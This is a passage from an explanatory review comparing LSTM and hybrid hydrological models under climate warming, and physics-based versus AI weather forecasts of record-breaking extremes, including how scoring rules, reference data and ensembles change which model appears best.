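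In HydroTuring, by contrast, the flood LSTM responded too weakly to warming. When the researchers warmed the artificial weather by 3 °C, the LSTM's runoff fell by only 0.088 millimetres for each extra millimetre of water that the air could evaporate, compared with 0.20 in the simple exact model. This doesn't contradict the overly strong response in the Alps, because the networks, training data and catchments all differ, but it does mean that one can't correct an LSTM's climate projections by assuming that it always overreacts. Bohl and colleagues cite earlier work in which even the direction of an LSTM's response to a change in climate depended on its training set and settings.

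The observed warming is also a fairly mild test. The 918 catchments range from lowlands to high mountains, and a mountain catchment that warms by 1.4 °C may become more like a lower one already in the training data. Much of this test may therefore involve covariate shift within the training support. Projections for several degrees of warming would go further outside that support, and no flow measurements exist yet to check them.

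### Rivers fed by snow

The hybrid's smaller loss of accuracy came from rivers fed mainly by rain. Its median KGE there was 0.71 in both the cool and warm periods, while the LSTM's fell from 0.76 to 0.71. In catchments where more than 30% of precipitation fell as snow, all the models lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the LSTM remained the most accurate throughout. Its KGE there in the five warmest years was 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the hybrid and 0.49 for the regional HBV.

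This is surprising at first, because HBV has an explicit store for snow and the LSTM has none. Bohl and colleagues compared the water in the simulated snow with reference data for Swiss and Austrian catchments. In the cool period, the snow held 24% too little water in the hybrid and 22% too little in the regional HBV. In the warmest years, the shortfalls were 33% and 37%. Less snow in winter means less meltwater in spring and summer, and both models underestimated the flow from April to July.

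One likely cause is the melt formula, which depends only on air temperature. Another is that gauges tend to miss some of the snow because wind carries it past them. A model that conserves water can't add the snow that gauges miss, just as HBV couldn't reproduce the Oregon floods from too little recorded rain. The LSTM can learn to add the missing water. In the warm period, it underestimated the flow of snow-fed rivers by 7%, compared with 14% for the hybrid and 24% for HBV.

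Hydrologists who fit HBV to a single river often include a factor that increases the recorded snowfall. Bohl and colleagues left this factor out because it is hard to transfer from one catchment to another. They suggest correcting the precipitation data before any model uses them. This would leave the water balance intact and might reduce the LSTM's advantage on these rivers.

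## Record-breaking weather and the effect of the scoring rule

Weather forecasters can also choose between mechanistic and purely learned models. A mechanistic, or physics-based, model starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere and solves the equations of motion step by step. A purely learned, or AI, model is a neural network that has learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on average scores, but researchers disagree on whether they also do so for weather more extreme than any on record.

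The physics-based model in most of these tests is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with an older version of ECMWF's model.

### The test that favoured physics

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 for each land grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They counted any value beyond those limits in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring cells. They compared HRES with three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which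 each give a single forecast without probabilities.

Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had a smaller root mean squared error than HRES. On the records alone, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks), and the gap was widest at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues infer that the AI models' predictions are implicitly capped near the most extreme training value, which would resemble the ceiling on an LSTM's flood predictions.

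Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and also concluded that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better. But only a few of those studies cover records, and the review excludes preprints, including several from 2026 that reach a different conclusion.

### How selection by outcome rewards exaggeration

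Scoring a model only on events that turned out to be extreme favours models that predict extremes too often, because their false alarms never enter the score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show this in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part μ (variance 1/3) and unpredictable noise (variance 2/3). The best single forecast is μ. A deliberately bad "extremist" forecast predicts μ + 2.5. Over all cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the best forecast and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, it is 2.12 for the best forecast and 1.61 for the extremist.

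The same simulation can produce errors that grow with the size of the event. Among cases with outcome y, the best forecast averages y/3, because extreme outcomes usually owe much of their size to noise. The average shortfall is therefore 2y/3, which is 1.33 for an outcome of 2 and 2 for an outcome of 3. It grows linearly even though the forecast has no cap and no case lies outside the range it covers. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to inferring a cap from such errors. The objection also applies when hydrologists score only the rarest flood peaks.

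Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compare two ways of focusing the squared error on extremes. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the study that favoured physics, is one of the co-authors. Let x be the forecast, y the outcome and t the old record. The outcome-weighted squared error averages (x − y)² over only the cases in which y exceeds t:

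owMSE = Σ rᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ is 1 if yᵢ > tᵢ and 0 otherwise.

The threshold-weighted squared error, twMSE, averages over all cases, and what each case adds depends on its type:

- hit (forecast and outcome both above t): (x − y)²
- miss (only the outcome above t): (y − t)²
- false alarm (only the forecast above t): (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y)
- correct negative (neither above t): 0

Suppose the record is 40 °C, and a cautious model and a bold one each forecast the same four days:

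| Day | Observed | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 41 (hit) | 42 (hit) |
| 2 | 41 | 39 (miss) | 42 (hit) |
| 3 | 38 | 39 (correct negative) | 42 (false alarm) |
| 4 | 35 | 35 (correct negative) | 36 (correct negative) |

The owMSE uses only days 1 and 2, giving (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for the cautious model and (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for the bold one. The twMSE uses all four days, giving (4 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.25 for the cautious model and (1 + 1 + 12 + 0)/4 = 3.5 for the bold one. The ranking reverses because of the false alarm on day 3.

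The twMSE isn't neutral either, because it can penalize errors of the same size differently. Forecasting 39 degrees when the outcome is 41 adds 1 to the total, while forecasting 41 when the outcome is 39 adds 3. Biegert and colleagues caution that this ratio does not reflect how the errors affect people. It arises because the twMSE, like the ordinary squared error, is lowest on average for forecasts of the mean, which most single-forecast AI models learn to produce.

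### Four models under one design

In their October comparison, Biegert and colleagues evaluated HRES and three AI models, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, using forecasts from 708 start times in 2022 at lead times of 1 to 10 days. All four started from the same ECMWF analysis (an estimate of the current weather), and the researchers checked the forecasts against later analyses of the same kind. As in the earlier study, they defined records by the 1979–2017 limits for each land grid cell and month.

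By owMSE, HRES was generally the best model for heat, cold and wind records. By twMSE, it was clearly the worst at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally the best. The table converts the published rates for heat into counts per 100 observed records.

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of twMSE from misses | Share from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 | 6.5% | 85.7% |
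| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 | 59.9% | 31.1% |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 | 28.0% | 58.8% |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 | 58.4% | 19.3% |

HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and the AI models predicted between 37% and 60% as many as occurred. False alarms also made up most of HRES's twMSE for cold and wind records. Misses were the largest part of the AI models' twMSE in every case except GraphCast's heat forecasts.

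For every 100 heat records, HRES caught 26 more than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. For someone who acts whenever a forecast exceeds the record, HRES is therefore the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. But an Aurora user could also issue warnings at a lower forecast temperature, which would catch more records and raise more false alarms.

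This possibility is related to the difference between calibration and discrimination. Biegert and colleagues split the twMSE into three parts:

mean score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. To separate the other two parts, the researchers replace each forecast with the average outcome that followed similar forecasts, never giving a higher forecast a lower replacement. Miscalibration is the error that this correction removes. Discrimination measures how much better the corrected forecasts are than always predicting the overall average. A model that predicts 38 °C whenever the temperature is about to reach 41 °C is badly calibrated but discriminates well.

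Discrimination was similar for all four models, although Pangu-Weather's was consistently the lowest. Most of the difference in twMSE came from miscalibration, which increased sharply with lead time for HRES.

### What the single forecasts contain after correction

Biegert and other colleagues had already compared models after correcting their forecasts. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, a preprint from June, used 702 start times in 2020 and records from 1979 to 2019. They turned each forecast from HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi into a probability distribution based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. They then scored the distribution above the record:

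twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the predicted probability of a value of at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. If a forecast gives no chance of a record and the old one falls by 2 degrees, the score is 2. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of breaking the record by 2 degrees and no record occurs, the score is 0.2² × 2 = 0.08. The score therefore counts misses and false alarms alike, and lower is better.

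GraphCast scored better than HRES for monthly records of every kind, including rainfall and air pressure, at every lead time. However, the researchers fitted the correction to the same year they tested, so the fit already included the new records. A forecaster would have to correct for record temperatures without having seen any, which is itself extrapolation. The researchers also fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, but only for HRES and Pangu-Weather. The ranking largely held for the highest and lowest 1% of values. At more extreme thresholds, the corrected forecasts generally fell further short of ideally corrected ones.

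### The pull toward the mean

Single-forecast AI models predict too few records partly because of how they are trained. Suppose that, given today's weather, the temperature in three days is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C. The expected squared error is 9 for a forecast of 39 °C and 18 for a forecast of either 36 °C or 42 °C. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to predict 39 °C and never forecasts a record above 40 °C, even though it may have learned that such a record has a 50% chance. A model capped at 40 °C could not predict 42 °C even if it were certain to occur. Both models would predict values that are too low in a test on records.

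HRES simulates one possible future, so it would predict either 36 or 42. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing such a forecast with an estimate of the mean confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

This argument explains why HRES misses fewer records, but not fully why its errors on them are smaller. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a forecaster could replace the best forecast with one random plausible outcome, μ plus fresh noise. This forecast exceeds any threshold as often as the real outcome does, so it misses fewer extremes than the best forecast does. But its squared error on the highest 5% of outcomes rises from 2.12 to about 2.79, because the fresh noise is unrelated to the real noise. Simulating one possible future therefore isn't enough to reduce a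 model's errors on extremes.

HRES must have had some other advantage. Overprediction could explain part of it on heat records, but not on cold and wind records, because HRES predicted about the right number of those. Its forecasts may also have contained better information about the next few days. Biegert and colleagues corrected every model's forecasts in a way that removes any reward for exaggeration, and HRES still scored best at short lead times in October. But their reference data came from ECMWF's own system, which probably also helped HRES.

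### When the reference data change the winner

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the standard AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. When they scored HRES and operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather all against HRES's analysis, HRES still had smaller errors on record-breaking weather.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and varied the reference data. In two-day forecasts of ERA5's heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5. When the same forecasts of the same events were measured against HRES's analysis, HRES had the smallest errors. For heat, this reversal persisted among cases in which both HRES and the AI model had predicted a record, so selection by outcome can't be the only cause.

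The results for wind were more consistent. HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records for every combination of reference data and every lead time. The evidence of a weakness in these AI models is therefore better for strong wind than for record heat.

The reference data also determine which events count as records. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record-breaking heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES's analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

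### Forecasts that give probabilities

A forecast can assign a 30% chance to a new record even if its average stays below the old one. A newer kind of AI model produces an ensemble, a set of possible futures whose spread represents the uncertainty. ECMWF has long produced a physics-based ensemble by running its model many times from slightly different starting states.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the ECMWF ensemble on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5. For forecasts of record occurrence three days ahead, the Brier score was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the ECMWF ensemble, and 21% lower for GenCast. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for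 WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

These results used HRES's analysis as the truth. With ERA5 as the truth, the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The AI models again did better, but by less, when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither had trained directly. Their Brier scores for records three days ahead were 10% and 7% better.

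Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using ERA5's records from 1979 to 2021. For forecasts two days ahead, all four had lower (better) threshold-weighted scores than the ECMWF ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. For wind, three scored 16–19% better than the ECMWF ensemble, and a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. The AI ensembles' advantages generally shrank at longer lead times.

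They also raised the threshold beyond the old record, by up to two standard deviations of the monthly extremes. At two standard deviations, the AI ensembles' advantage for heat grew to 55–62%. But only 28 cases of such heat occurred over land, and many of them may belong to the same few events. In those cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the ECMWF ensemble's. Its overall score was still 61% better, because the ECMWF ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but a model can do so and still predict the most extreme heat poorly when it occurs. Part of the ECMWF ensemble's overprediction may also reflect a difference between its own climate and that of ERA5.

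### Physics with a learned correction

Hybrid forecasts can do well on extremes. Wessel and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical correction to the ECMWF ensemble's temperatures from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the correction improved the Brier score for records by 14% and cut the share of records above every ensemble member to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, as they occurred only 0.72 times as often as its probabilities implied. This suggests that the bell-shaped distribution used in the correction has too wide a tail for record heat.

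Other hybrids use an AI model for the large-scale weather and a physics-based model for the detail. Messori and colleagues describe a regional physics-based model that simulated the floods in northern China in July 2023. When its boundary conditions (the weather at the edges of its region) came from Pangu-Weather instead of a physics-based global model, it gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days. They report that hybrids generally improve on physics-based models alone but can still lose skill in extreme or unusual conditions.

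### Record outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

A local weather record does not necessarily require a model to extrapolate, because extrapolation concerns the model's inputs, which here describe the whole atmosphere at the start of the forecast. A global model's training data may include similar weather elsewhere. In 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the maximum for its region in the training data, yet GraphCast and another AI model, AIFS, predicted it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes this to learning from similar events in other regions. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the atmosphere can also be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record.

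A more direct test of extrapolation is to remove a kind of weather from the training data everywhere and retrain the model. Messori and colleagues report two such experiments. Scher and Messori (2019) used the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three simple chaotic equations. A neural network trained on all of the system's states reproduced it almost perfectly, but a network trained without one region of states did very badly in that region. Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, without strong tropical cyclones, and it predicted Category 5 storms, the strongest class, poorly. Zhang and colleagues report that its cyclone forecasts improve substantially when the training data include such storms.

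These experiments are stronger evidence of failure to extrapolate than the tests on local records, because the model had no similar cases from other places to learn from. They don't show that AI models predict strong cyclones poorly when the training data include them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes an AI ensemble that learned from global weather data and a database of past cyclones. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as forecasts that leading operational models made at least a day later.
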